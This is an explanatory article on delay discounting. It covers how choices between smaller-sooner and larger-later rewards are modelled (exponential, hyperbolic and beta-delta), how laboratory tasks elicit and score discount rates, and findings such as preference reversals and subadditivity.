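# Choosing Between Smaller-Sooner and Larger-Later Rewards: The Laboratory Task and Everyday Saving and Planning

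## What is a choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward?

A person who can have either $20 today or $30 in a week is choosing between a smaller-sooner reward (the $20) and a larger-later reward (the $30). Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists ask people questions like this, usually many in a row, and use the answers to estimate how fast a reward loses value as the wait for it gets longer.

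A choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward is a kind of intertemporal choice. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines intertemporal choices as decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times. The examples in *Intertemporal choice* (Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein, 2007) range from how much to eat at a meal to education, marriage and savings. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) adds whether it is worth getting out of bed to take a medicine.

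Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that, in the formal theory, impatience means only that a person would rather have a given good thing earlier than later, such as 1,000 euros today instead of in a year. Almost anyone would count as impatient on that definition, so researchers try to measure how much of the later reward a person will give up to have something sooner. The loss of value with waiting is called delay discounting. *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains* (2019) reports that many researchers believe it captures at least one form of self-control, the ability to delay gratification.

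People can discount a later reward for different reasons. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will arrive and the chance that one's tastes will change. They use "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed satisfaction itself. Someone who takes the $20 because she suspects the experimenter will forget to pay next week is discounting the $30, but she may have no time preference. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she has one.

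### What the question settles in advance

In the standard question, a participant chooses once between two options, each with a fixed amount and date. She cannot propose an alternative, such as $25 in three days. She does not have to guess the size or date of the later payment, and after choosing the later $30, she does not have to keep refusing the earlier $20 for the rest of the week.

The psychologist Walter Mischel's "marshmallow" experiments, by contrast, fixed less of the choice in advance. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) describes how a child aged three to five sat alone in a room and could either ring a bell at any time to get a less preferred treat or wait for the experimenter to return and get a better one. The experimenter returned after 15 minutes, but the children did not know how long the wait would be, so they faced the same decision again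 at every moment.

Most decisions outside the laboratory are even less clearly defined. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) gives the example of an afternoon snack. The pleasure of eating it lasts seconds or minutes. Over the next few hours, the person is less hungry, may feel sluggish, and enjoys dinner less. The snack may also have a small effect on health over a very long time and help to start a habit. None of these consequences has a stated size or date, and the person is not choosing between two listed options.

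Because the task fixes the amounts and delays, researchers can measure how much a delay reduces a reward's value to a person. If she finds $20 now as good as $30 in a week, the $30 keeps two thirds of its value when delayed by a week. The $20 is her indifference point for that payment, and plotting her indifference points at different delays gives a curve of how the value changes with delay.

### The discounted utility model

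Economists' standard way of describing such trade-offs is the discounted utility model, which the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. A person in the model compares whole plans of consumption, and the value of a plan is a weighted sum of the satisfaction it yields in each period:

U = w(0)·u(c₀) + w(1)·u(c₁) + w(2)·u(c₂) + …

Here U is the value of the plan as the person sees it today. She consumes c₀ in the present period, c₁ in the next, and so on. The function u converts each period's consumption into utility, meaning her satisfaction during that period. The discount function w gives the weight that utility keeps at each delay, with w(0) set to 1 so that present utility counts in full. If a plan yields 10 units of utility in each of three periods, and the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the plan is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 today.

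In Samuelson's version, the weights shrink by the same proportion with every period, so w(n) = 1/(1 + ρ)ⁿ, where n is the number of periods and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5% a year, utility ten years away has about 61% of the weight of utility today.

The formula rests on some strong assumptions. It counts each period separately, so what a person ate last night should not affect her choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Frederick and colleagues use this example to show how unrealistic the assumption is. The formula also assumes that she judges every offer by its effect on her whole plan. If she were offered $10,000 in five years in return for $5,000 today, she would have to work out how her spending would change in every year from then on. Frederick and colleagues suspect that this is often too difficult.

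### Three discount functions

Researchers who analyse choices between dated payments usually simplify the model by using the payment itself instead of the utility of consumption. They write V for the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. Most of the literature uses one of three rules for how D affects V.

**Exponential discounting** is Samuelson's rule, V = A·δᴰ, where the discount factor δ (delta) is below 1 and equals 1/(1 + ρ). The discount compounds like interest on a loan. With δ = 0.95 per day, a reward loses 5% of its remaining value with each further day of delay, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away.

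**Hyperbolic discounting** follows the rule V = A/(1 + kD), where k measures how steeply the person discounts. The discount rate is k/(1 + kD), which falls as the delay D grows. With k = 0.1 per day, the rate is 10% a day at zero delay, about 3.3% at 20 days and 2% at 40 days. Psychologists have mostly used some version of this curve.

**Beta-delta discounting**, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, keeps the exponential rule for the long run but adds a penalty for any reward that is not immediate. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward after D periods has a weight of β·δᴰ, with β (beta) below 1. The factor β represents present bias, the extra weight given to what happens now compared with any later time. Ericson and Laibson note that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of its descendants. Behavioural economists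 later applied it to successive periods of one person's life.

### A preference reversal, step by step

The practical difference between these rules appears when both rewards are delayed by the same additional time. Suppose a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per day can choose between $50 today and $100 in 20 days. The immediate $50 keeps its full value. The $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.1 × 20) = 100/3, or about $33.30, so she takes the $50.

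Researchers call an equal delay added to both dates a front-end delay. With a front-end delay of 30 days, the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 0.1 × 30) = 50/4, or $12.50. The $100, now 50 days away, is worth 100/(1 + 0.1 × 50) = 100/6, or about $16.70. She now prefers the $100, although the amounts and the 20-day gap between them haven't changed. This switch from preferring the smaller-sooner reward when it is near to preferring the larger-later one when both are further away is called a preference reversal. In this example, the two options are equally valuable at a front-end delay of ten days, when each is worth $25.

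An exponential discounter never switches. The table sets the same offers before a second person, whose discount factor is 0.95 per day.

| Delay added to both options | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1: $50 against $100 | Exponential, δ = 0.95: $50 against $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 against 33.3 | 50.0 against 35.8 |
| 10 days | 25.0 against 25.0 | 29.9 against 21.5 |
| 30 days | 12.5 against 16.7 | 10.7 against 7.7 |

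In the exponential column both values shrink, but the $100 is always worth about 72% as much as the $50. If the earlier payment is t days away, the ratio of the two values is (100·δᵗ⁺²⁰)/(50·δᵗ), which simplifies to 2·δ²⁰ and so does not depend on t. A more patient exponential discounter, with a δ above about 0.966, would choose the $100 whatever the value of t.

Economists call this property time consistency, meaning that a person who learns nothing new keeps to her plan. Among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, only the exponential guarantees it. Consistency requires that an extra wait of b days reduce the weight by the same proportion whenever that wait begins, so w(a + b)/w(a) cannot depend on a. When a is zero, this ratio equals w(b), because w(0) = 1, so w(a + b) = w(a)·w(b). A declining weight that satisfies this equation for all delays must be a fixed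 number raised to the power of the delay.

The economist Robert Strotz (1956) proved the point in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If she discounts at a constant rate, the two years have the same relative importance for her in 1957 as they had in 1956, so she keeps her plan. Under any other discounting rule, she will generally want to revise it. Strotz thought that someone who didn't notice this would typically become a spendthrift. Someone who did could "precommit" by removing later options or arranging a penalty for misbehaviour, or could settle for a plan she would actually follow.

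The argument depends on the weight of a reward changing with its distance from the present. Strotz contrasted this with a weight that depends on the calendar date, using the pleasure of champagne on September 26 as an example. If the date matters because it is a birthday, its importance need not change as the day approaches. Likewise, in the dollar example, a person who chooses $50 today but $100 when both payments are a month further off has reversed her preference across two questions. We can infer that she will also change her mind when the month is up only if we assume she will discount then as she does now.

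Beta-delta discounting also produces reversals, but only once one of the outcomes becomes immediate, because β applies equally to any two future dates and cancels out. The hyperbolic discounter in the dollar example, by contrast, switched while the first payment was still days away. Berns and colleagues give an example with β = ½ and δ = 1, so that everything in the future has half weight. An investment takes 4 units of effort at once and returns 6 units later. Well in advance, it is worth ½(−4) + ½(6) = 1, and the person plans to do it. When the moment comes, the effort has full weight, the sum is −4 + 3 = −1, and she backs out.

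### From saving to dated payments

An older question about saving lies behind these formulas. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations were richer than others. Adam Smith had pointed to the amount of labour a country devotes to producing capital. Rae argued that this amount depended on a psychological factor, the "effective desire of accumulation". According to Frederick and colleagues, Rae thought that concern for one's heirs and habits of prudence strengthened this desire, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of pleasures close at hand weakened it. He observed that sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts, and that people who spent freely in unhealthy climates lived economically once they moved to healthy ones.

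Later economists added motives and formalized the choice. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants. He also began to treat the choice as a technical problem of allocating resources to oneself at different times. Irving Fisher drew it as a diagram in 1930, with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. Samuelson then combined all the motives into the single number ρ.

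As Fievet shows, Samuelson had a different purpose, to measure the utility of income. He imagined a person spreading a sum of money over time because her pattern of spending would reveal the shape of her utility function. Discounting was a step toward that measurement. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound-interest formula, since nobody had yet produced evidence that people behave as it describes.

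The first serious challenge came from psychology. In *Specious Reward*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (1975) credited economists with being the first social scientists to notice people who sharply discount the future. He singled out Strotz, whose sketch of the discount function fell steeply at first and then flattened. Behavioural psychologists already had a curve of that shape. Ainslie has traced it to the matching law, a regularity in how pigeons divide their pecks between two sources of food. Under that law, a reward's value is proportional to its size and inversely proportional to its delay. The 1 in the denominator of A/(1 + kD) keeps the value from becoming infinite when the delay is zero.

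In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) tested directly whether changing the delay to both rewards would reverse pigeons' preferences. Six birds chose between two lit keys. Pecking the green key gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and pecking the white key gave 4 seconds of access after a delay 4 seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute regardless of the choice, so choosing the earlier reward did not make the next meal come sooner. When the shared delay was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As the delay increased, all six switched to the larger one before the delay reached 8 seconds. When the delay returned to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to the smaller reward and two stayed with the larger.

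It is uncertain how far such results apply to people. Berns and colleagues point out that for our nearest evolutionary relatives, a delayed reward loses nearly all its value within about a minute, while most people can care about events decades away. They leave open whether the similar curves in humans and animals reflect a shared mechanism or only an analogy.

In the same year as the pigeon paper, the economist Richard Thaler published a survey in which respondents imagined a prize they could collect at once and named the sum that would make waiting equally attractive. For a $15 prize, according to *Exponential discounting anomalies*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, the median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. With continuous compounding, these are yearly rates of about 277%, 139% and 63%. An exponential discounter's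 rate would be the same for every wait. The hyperbolic rule fits the answers better, but not exactly, because they imply a k of 4, then 3, then about 1.9 per year.

Wang and Monterosso write that human versions of the task took their logic from the animal work but mostly described delays in words and numbers instead of making the subject wait through them. In a typical item, someone chooses between $10 in 1 day and $15 in 25 days. Economists had a different reason for using money. Their model concerns utility, which an experimenter cannot hand out, and according to Cohen and colleagues, researchers considered money the next best thing. In a sample of 222 publications that Cohen and colleagues found from 1980 to 2014, more than 60% used choices between earlier and later payments. Participants in these studies chose between two payments whose amounts and dates someone else had set, whereas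 Rae's savers decided for themselves how much to put aside, with no date attached to the benefit.

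## How is a delay-discounting task built and scored?

Researchers can learn little about how fast a person discounts from a single choice between $20 today and $30 in a week. If she takes the $20, the delayed $30 is worth less than $20 to her, but it could be worth $19 or $2. In a delay-discounting task, she makes a series of these choices in which one of the amounts changes until her preference switches. Her indifference point lies between the amounts on either side of the switch. Researchers usually repeat the search at several delays, and their choice of search method affects the discount rate they find.

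### Lists, single questions and blanks

In a multiple price list, all the choices for one delay appear together in order. Cohen and colleagues give the example of $10 today or $11 tomorrow, then $10 today or $12 tomorrow, and so on. A participant should switch to the later payment when it becomes large enough and keep choosing it from then on. Seeing the whole list makes her less likely to contradict herself. In *Procedures for Eliciting Time Preferences*, Freeman, Manzini and colleagues (2016) made contradictions impossible by having participants move a slider to the row where they wanted to switch. Each list compared €20 in one, two or four months with an amount paid tomorrow, which fell from €20 to €0.50 over 40 rows.

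Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, point out that when a participant answers a list consistently, the researcher can't tell whether she considered every row or had learned what a sensible pattern looks like. A list also locates the indifference point only within the gap between two rows. In one of their lists, a participant might prefer $300 now to $475 in ten years, but $900 in ten years to $300 now. Hardisty and colleagues would score her as indifferent at the midpoint, $687.50, which gives a hyperbolic k of about 0.13 per year, although her answers fit any k from 0.058 to 0.20.

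Researchers can instead show the questions one at a time in random order. Neuroscientists favour this format because they can link brain activity to the offer on the screen. But participants can't see their earlier answers, and may turn down $13 tomorrow after accepting $12. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring time preference*, consider this the format's main weakness, since a person who switches back and forth has no single indifference point.

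In matching, participants fill in a missing amount. Hardisty and colleagues asked how large a payment in six months would have to be to be as attractive as $300 immediately. Each answer is an exact indifference point, and the question suggests no amounts for the later payment. Matching was also faster in their second survey, with a median completion time of 6.3 minutes, compared with 7.8 for a list. However, indifference is an unfamiliar idea, and Hardisty and colleagues had noticed in earlier work that people struggled to come up with a number on their own. Choices between stated amounts also predicted behaviour outside the task somewhat better than matching did.

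### The adjusting-amount procedure

In an adjusting-amount procedure, a computer sets each offer according to the participant's previous answers. Hampton, Asadi and Olson (2018), in *Good Things for Those Who Wait*, used one with 3,000 American adults. The later reward was always a hypothetical $1,000, at delays from one day to one year, and the first immediate offer was $500. The next immediate offer was lower if the participant took the immediate money and higher if she chose to wait. Each new offer was halfway between the amounts that still bracketed her indifference point.

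Suppose that $1,000 in 30 days is worth $800 now to a participant. Her first six choices would run as follows.

| Offered now | Her choice | Her indifference point lies between |
|---|---|---|
| $500.00 | Wait for $1,000 | $500 and $1,000 |
| $750.00 | Wait for $1,000 | $750 and $1,000 |
| $875.00 | Take it now | $750 and $875 |
| $812.50 | Take it now | $750 and $812.50 |
| $781.25 | Wait for $1,000 | $781.25 and $812.50 |
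| $796.88 | Wait for $1,000 | $796.88 and $812.50 |

Four more choices narrow the range to less than a dollar, and the search ends at $800. Putting $800 into the hyperbolic formula gives 800 = 1,000/(1 + 30k), so 1 + 30k = 1.25 and k = 0.0083 per day.

Each answer halves the range, so even a short series of choices is fairly precise. Garofalo, Degni and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evidence on Delay Discounting*, used only five choices at each of six delays, with a later reward of €40 and a first immediate offer of €20. Their estimate of the indifference point was the amount a sixth question would have offered, which is within about 63 cents of the true value if the participant answers consistently.

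A participant may choose by mistake, and an early mistake can distort the whole estimate. If €40 later is worth €35 now to her but she takes the first €20 by mistake, the next immediate offer will be €10. Even if she then waits every time, the offers will rise only to €15, €17.50 and €18.75, and her estimate will end below €20. The opening offer may also influence which amounts seem reasonable. Haynes, Kvam and Olino (2026), in *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning*, drew it at random from $200, $500 and $800 so that a single starting point would not bias everyone's answers in the same direction.

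Hardisty and colleagues hoped that adjusting the offers would improve on a fixed list, but they found no compelling advantage. In their second study, 13% of participants who received adjusted offers of gains initially gave inconsistent answers across delays, compared with 2% using a list and none using matching. With adjusted offers, 10% dropped out before the end, compared with 3% using a list.

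### The 27-item questionnaire

Many psychologists use the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a ready-made set of 27 questions also known by the name of the psychologist Kris Kirby. Participants can answer it on paper because the offers are fixed. Each question corresponds to one discount rate, the k at which its two options would be equally good.

One item offers $31 now or $85 in 7 days. The two options are worth the same when 31 = 85/(1 + 7k), which gives a discount rate, k, of about 0.25 per day. A person who takes the $31 must have a higher k, and a person who waits must have a lower one. At the other extreme, *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* (2026) gives a rate of 0.00016 for the choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, so only someone who hardly discounts at all would wait for the extra dollar.

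Two answers can set a lower and an upper bound on a person's discount rate, k. Someone who chooses $41 today over $75 in 20 days has a k above 0.041. If the same person chooses $60 in 14 days over $25 today, their k is below 0.10. Scorers take the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of their product), which here is 0.064. An ordinary average would be proportionally closer to the upper bound.

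The full scoring allows for different rates at different reward sizes. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* (2017) describes three groups of nine items, with small, medium and large later rewards. For each group, the scorer finds the k that agrees with most of the person's choices. The geometric mean of the three values is the person's overall k. Researchers usually analyse its logarithm, because a few very high values would otherwise dominate the results. The questions are not ordered by rate. According to *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders* (2016), their order is also unrelated to the amounts and delays, which makes it harder to answer by following a pattern.

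A simpler score is the proportion of questions on which someone chooses the later reward. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* (2021), this proportion correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k, so it put people in nearly the same order without any formula. The proportion is useful only for comparing people who answered the same items, whereas k at least has a unit.

The questionnaire is quick but coarse. People whose rates lie beyond its highest item all take the immediate reward every time and score 0.25, so it can't distinguish between them. *Distinct delay discounting patterns in anorexia nervosa* (Meneguzzo, Ladduca and colleagues, 2025) replaced money with exercise, offering 31 minutes now or 85 minutes in 7 days. The 124 participants without an eating disorder had an average k of 0.22, close to that limit. The usual scoring makes them very steep discounters, but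 someone who doesn't want to exercise for 85 minutes would give the same answers. The k for an item is meaningful only if the participant regards the larger amount as better.

### From indifference points to a score

A task with several delays gives several indifference points, which may not all lie on one hyperbolic curve. Suppose the participant who valued $1,000 in 30 days at $800 also values it at $500 with a delay of 180 days and at $400 with a delay of 360 days. Taken separately, these answers imply a k of 0.0083, 0.0056 and 0.0042 per day. Researchers usually choose the single k whose curve passes closest to all the points. Garofalo and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve accounted for a median of 75% of the variation in a participant's indifference points. The figure ranged from zero to 99% across individuals, so k was a very poor summary of some participants' answers.

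The area under the curve measures discounting without assuming a formula for it. The researcher plots each delay as a fraction of the longest one and each indifference point as a fraction of the later reward, then joins the points with straight lines. Between two neighbouring points, the area is (x₂ − x₁)(y₁ + y₂)/2, where x is the delay and y the value. The total is 1 for someone who doesn't discount and approaches 0 for someone to whom delayed rewards are worthless.

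In the example, the curve starts at a value of 1 with no delay, then falls to 0.8 a twelfth of the way to the longest delay, 0.5 halfway and 0.4 at the end. The areas under its three segments are 0.075, 0.271 and 0.225, which sum to 0.57. The first month contributes only 13% of the total, although a third of the loss in value happens then. Long gaps between delays count more than short ones, so the score depends on which delays the researcher chose and isn't comparable between tasks with different longest delays.

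Economists often report a more basic measure than either score, the required rate of return. If a person is indifferent between an amount x₁ at one date and a larger amount x₂ at a later date, her required rate of return is ln(x₂/x₁), where ln is the natural logarithm. For someone indifferent between $20 today and $30 in a week, it is ln 1.5, or 40.5%. The ordinary percentage increase is 50%, but logarithmic returns can be added across successive periods. The 40.5% applies to that week, and Cohen and colleagues do not convert it to a yearly rate.

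The required rate of return is an observation about two payments. To infer a preference from it, meaning how much less a person cares about later satisfaction, researchers have to assume when she will spend the money and how much satisfaction it will bring. If satisfaction rises in proportion to money, the later week has a weight of 20/30, or 0.67. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of the amount, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, the weight is √20/√30, or 0.82. The same answer therefore implies that she discounts later satisfaction by 33% in the first case and 18% in the second. Economists call her utility curved in the second case, and a researcher who ignores the curvature will overestimate her discounting.

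### Dividing money between two dates

Researchers can estimate the curvature by adding a second price list, in which participants choose between gambles. Someone who quickly loses interest in extra money should avoid risking a sure amount for a bigger prize. The researcher uses the participant's answers to correct the discount rate from the first list. This works only if the same curvature applies to the participant's choices about risk and about time.

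Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, measured both with a single task, the convex time budget. In it, 97 students each made 45 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. A later token was usually worth $0.20, and an earlier one between $0.10 and $0.20. When an earlier token was worth $0.16 and a later one $0.20, a student could have $16 at the earlier date, $20 at the later date, or a mixture such as $8 earlier and $10 later.

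When someone splits tokens between the two dates, the split shows how curved their utility is. For example, two people might both give the later date 90% of the weight of the earlier one. The first person's satisfaction is proportional to money, so a later token is worth 0.9 × $0.20, or $0.18, to her. She puts all her tokens on the earlier date when tokens there pay $0.19, and all on the later date when earlier tokens pay $0.16. The second person's satisfaction rises with the square root of money, so she prefers to have some at each date. She allocates about 54 tokens to the earlier date at $0.19 and about 50 at $0.16. The more sharply the allocation responds to the exchange rate, the less curved the utility. Researchers can then estimate the discount rate from how the allocation changes with the gap between the dates.

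Andreoni and Sprenger estimated average discount rates of 25% to 35% a year, well below the rates above 100% that are common with price lists. Their students also completed the double price list. The two methods gave fairly similar rankings of who discounted most, but the curvature estimated from a student's budgets was unrelated to that student's choices between gambles. This is a problem for methods that estimate curvature from gambles.

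A convex budget works less well when participants put all the money on one date instead of splitting it, as many do. Almost 35% of the students behaved exactly as if their utility had no curvature. An all-or-nothing answer gives only a limit on a person's discount rate, much as a single choice does. Wang and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger, 80.7% of allocations were all-or-nothing when both payments were certain, but only 26.1% when each had a 50% chance of arriving. Cohen and colleagues describe a comparison in which convex budgets predicted answers to new questions better than the double price list did. They note that this version of the budget task and all the new questions used matching, which may have given the budget task an advantage.

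### How far the format changes the estimate

If people had fixed discount rates, two sound methods should find the same rates. Freeman and colleagues tested this by giving one group of 64 people a price list and another group of 64 a matching task. To reward honest answers in the matching task, they used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. A participant stated the lowest amount she would accept tomorrow instead of €20 in, say, a month. A computer then drew an amount between €0.50 and €20. If the drawn amount was at least as high as hers, she would receive it tomorrow. Otherwise, she would wait for the €20.

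She could not gain by misstating her indifference point, because her answer decided only whether she waited. Suppose €15 tomorrow was as good to her as €20 in a month, but she claimed to need €18. If the computer drew €17, she would have to wait for the €20, although she preferred €17 tomorrow. For the price-list group, a computer picked one row at random and carried out the participant's choice in that row, which created the same incentive to answer truthfully.

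The answers still differed. For a one-month wait, the median indifference point was €15 with the list and €18 with matching. Across all the delays, the average inferred discount rate was 38% a month with the list and 19% with matching. Freeman and colleagues suggest that people who have to name a sum pay more attention to money and less to the delay. Some participants may also have asked for more because they misunderstood the draw and thought they would receive the amount they named. To reduce confusion, Freeman and colleagues had kept only people who passed a test on the instructions.

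Matching does not always produce the lower rate. Hardisty and colleagues found opposite results in two studies with hypothetical payments. The table gives the median k per year for gains.

| Format | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| Fixed list | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| Adjusted offers | 2.55 | 0.81 |

Someone with a k of 0.75 values $300 now as much as $525 in a year, while someone with a k of 1.59 values it as much as $777. Hardisty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the range of amounts on offer. The later payments went up to $85,000 in the first study's list but only to $10,000 in the second's. People who see a very large top offer may think it is normal to demand a lot for waiting, and a low top offer prevents impatient people from expressing how much they want.

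The range can't explain the whole change, because matching involves no offers and its median still more than doubled. The second study also differed in its participants, scenario and delays. The first study provides better evidence because Hardisty and colleagues varied the order of the tasks. Participants gave higher rates in matching when they had already seen the offers in a list or an adjusting task. The same people's answers in matching and choice had a rank correlation of only 0.52. People who discounted steeply in one format tended to do so in the other, but a discount rate means little without the format and range of amounts that produced it.

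### Paying participants and delaying both rewards

Economists usually pay participants according to their answers, to give them a reason to answer truthfully. They rarely pay for every choice, because that would be expensive and someone who had already earned a good deal might answer the later questions differently. Instead, they commonly draw one choice at random and pay for that one. In *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting* (2024), for example, 310 university students in China answered the Kirby questionnaire knowing that one of their 27 choices would determine a real payment. Since any choice might be selected, participants should treat each as if it were the only one. The incentive is weak, though, because each choice has only a small chance of being paid.

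Random payment does not stop participants from answering strategically in an adjusting procedure, because their answers change later offers. Cohen and colleagues describe a task that raises the later amount whenever someone chooses the immediate one. A shrewd participant could pretend to be impatient at first and collect a much larger delayed reward afterwards. If the task adjusts the immediate amount instead, as in the $1,000 example, she could pretend to be patient. Choosing to wait three times would raise the immediate offer from $500 to $937.50. This strategy does not work with a price list, because her answers do not affect the offers.

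Payments today and next month also have to be equally reliable and convenient. If participants collect today's money before leaving the laboratory but must trust the experimenter to send later payments, they may choose today's money out of caution. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) warn that this risk, if uncontrolled, can look like present bias.

In their study of convex budgets, they therefore delivered all payments, including same-day ones, to students' locked campus mailboxes. They split each student's $10 participation fee into $5 on each date, so that she would receive two cheques whatever she chose and putting all her tokens on one date would be no more convenient. Students addressed the envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. The cheques came from Professor Andreoni's account at the campus credit union, and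 students received his business card in case a cheque failed to arrive. In a survey, 97% said they trusted they would be paid.

A front-end delay is a simpler way to make the options alike. In Freeman and colleagues' experiment, the early payment was always due tomorrow, so participants had to trust the experimenters whichever option they chose. Using only delayed payments, however, researchers can't measure the extra appeal of money available at once. To measure that, they ask similar questions with and without the delay. Wang and colleagues describe pairing a choice between today and next week with a choice between a month from now and a week after that.

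Suppose a participant is indifferent between $20 in a month and $25 a week later, and also between $20 today and $30 in a week. If satisfaction is proportional to money, the distant pair gives a weekly discount factor δ of 20/25, or 0.8. The near pair gives β × δ = 20/30, or 0.67, so β is 0.83. If she doubts that the experimenter will pay her next week, some of that doubt will appear as present bias.

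### Real and hypothetical rewards

Many researchers avoid these practical problems by using imaginary money. This let Hampton and colleagues ask thousands of people about $1,000, and it let Hardisty and colleagues, in their first study, offer a payment in 50 years. Hampton and colleagues justify the practice by saying earlier work found no systematic difference between real and hypothetical choices.

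The studies of real and hypothetical rewards that Cohen and colleagues review mostly agree, but many were very small, including one with six participants. Another study found a correlation of 0.92 between people's discount rates for real and hypothetical rewards, and a third found no significant difference between the two. The experiments in both studies had only 20 to 40 participants each. The average rates for real and hypothetical rewards were similar, but the margins of error were wide, so a moderate effect of real money could easily have gone unnoticed. The high correlation shows only that people who discount more steeply than others when rewards are hypothetical also tend to do so when they are real. Everyone could still discount more steeply when the money is real.

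Some larger comparisons had other problems. In their raw data, the economists Coller and Williams found that participants required higher rates of return when the money was real. After they adjusted for participants' characteristics, the required rates were lower with real money than with hypothetical money. They blamed inadequate randomization, which had left different kinds of people in the two conditions. Kirby compared separate studies and found steeper discounting in those with real rewards, but the studies with hypothetical rewards had offered larger sums, and people tend to be more patient when more money is at stake.

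Stronger evidence comes from rural Uganda, where Ubfal (2016), in *How general are time preferences?*, used real and hypothetical choices to measure discount rates for money and for goods such as sugar and meat. Cohen and colleagues report that in a sample of 449, discount rates across six goods did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical rewards. This is the best support so far for using hypothetical questions, although they want larger and more representative samples.

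## What patterns do the answers show, and what produces them?

Most participants in delay-discounting tasks require a different monthly rate of return when the length of the wait, the amount of money, or the wording of the question changes. A person who discounted at a constant rate, as the exponential model assumes, and got the same satisfaction from every extra dollar would require the same rate for a long wait as for a short one, and for $3,000 as for $15, however the researcher worded the question. Participants' answers depart from this model in regular ways, and a hyperbolic discount function accounts for only some of these departures.

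### Longer, later and divided waits

People usually demand less for each month of waiting as the wait gets longer. In Thaler's survey, the yearly rate people required to delay a $15 prize fell from 277% over three months to 63% over three years. Cohen and colleagues report that Chapman and Elstein found a similar decline for health and holidays. Curved utility, in which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last, makes the decline harder to explain. A longer wait calls for a larger payment, so curved utility should lead people to demand more per month for the longer wait.

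If hyperbolic discounting causes the decline, a front-end delay should also make people much more patient. With money, the effect is usually small. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated a β of 0.97, meaning that a payment lost only 3% of its value by not being immediate. The effect was larger for work that required effort. One exception with money is a study by Keren and Roelofsma, which Read, Frederick and Airoldi describe in *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012). The two payments were four weeks apart. When the smaller one was immediate, 82% of people chose it, but only 37% did so when it was 26 weeks away.

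Dohmen and colleagues asked a representative sample of Germans about three waits: from now to six months, from six months to twelve, and from now to twelve. According to Cohen and colleagues, participants required about the same yearly rate for each of the six-month waits, but a lower rate for the full year. They were therefore more patient when the wait was longer, but not when it started later.

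The Germans' answers are an example of subadditivity, which means that people discount a period more in total when a researcher divides it into parts. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in six months, and between $120 in six months and $144 in a year. To be consistent, she should find $100 today as good as $144 in a year. But if the researcher asks her directly about the full year, she might need only about $130 to wait.

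The gap in this example matches the average in Read (2001), *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, where the required rate of return was 40% higher for a divided period than for an undivided one. All three of Read's experiments showed strong subadditivity, and none gave evidence of declining impatience apart from it. Those experiments used choices between stated amounts, but Read and Roelofsma, in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found the same effect with matching. For short intervals, however, Scholten and Read (2004), in *Interval effects*, found the opposite, with people discounting more per unit of time as the interval grew.

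### Why no single discount function fits

Let w(t) be any discount function, with the delay t in months. A payment in six months has weight w(6)/w(0) relative to one today, and a payment in twelve months has weight w(12)/w(6) relative to one in six. Multiplying these ratios gives w(12)/w(0), the relative weight over the whole year, because w(6) cancels. This holds for any shape of function, so no discount function of this kind can produce subadditivity.

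The table compares three rules that all give a payment in a year about 45% of the weight of a payment today. The two hyperbolic rules have a k of 0.1 per month.

| Rule | First six months | Second six months | The two multiplied | Whole year asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hyperbolic in distance from today | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hyperbolic in the length of the wait | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

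An exponential discounter treats the two halves of the year alike, as the Germans did, but requires the same yearly rate for the whole year as for each half. An ordinary hyperbolic discounter requires a lower rate for the whole year than for the first six months, but only because she discounts the second six months less steeply. The third rule reproduces both findings because its discount, 1/(1 + k(t₂ − t₁)), depends only on the gap between the two payment dates, t₁ and t₂. Cohen and colleagues attribute this rule to Kable and Glimcher, who found that the steep part of the curve began at the earliest reward on offer, even when that reward was 60 days away.

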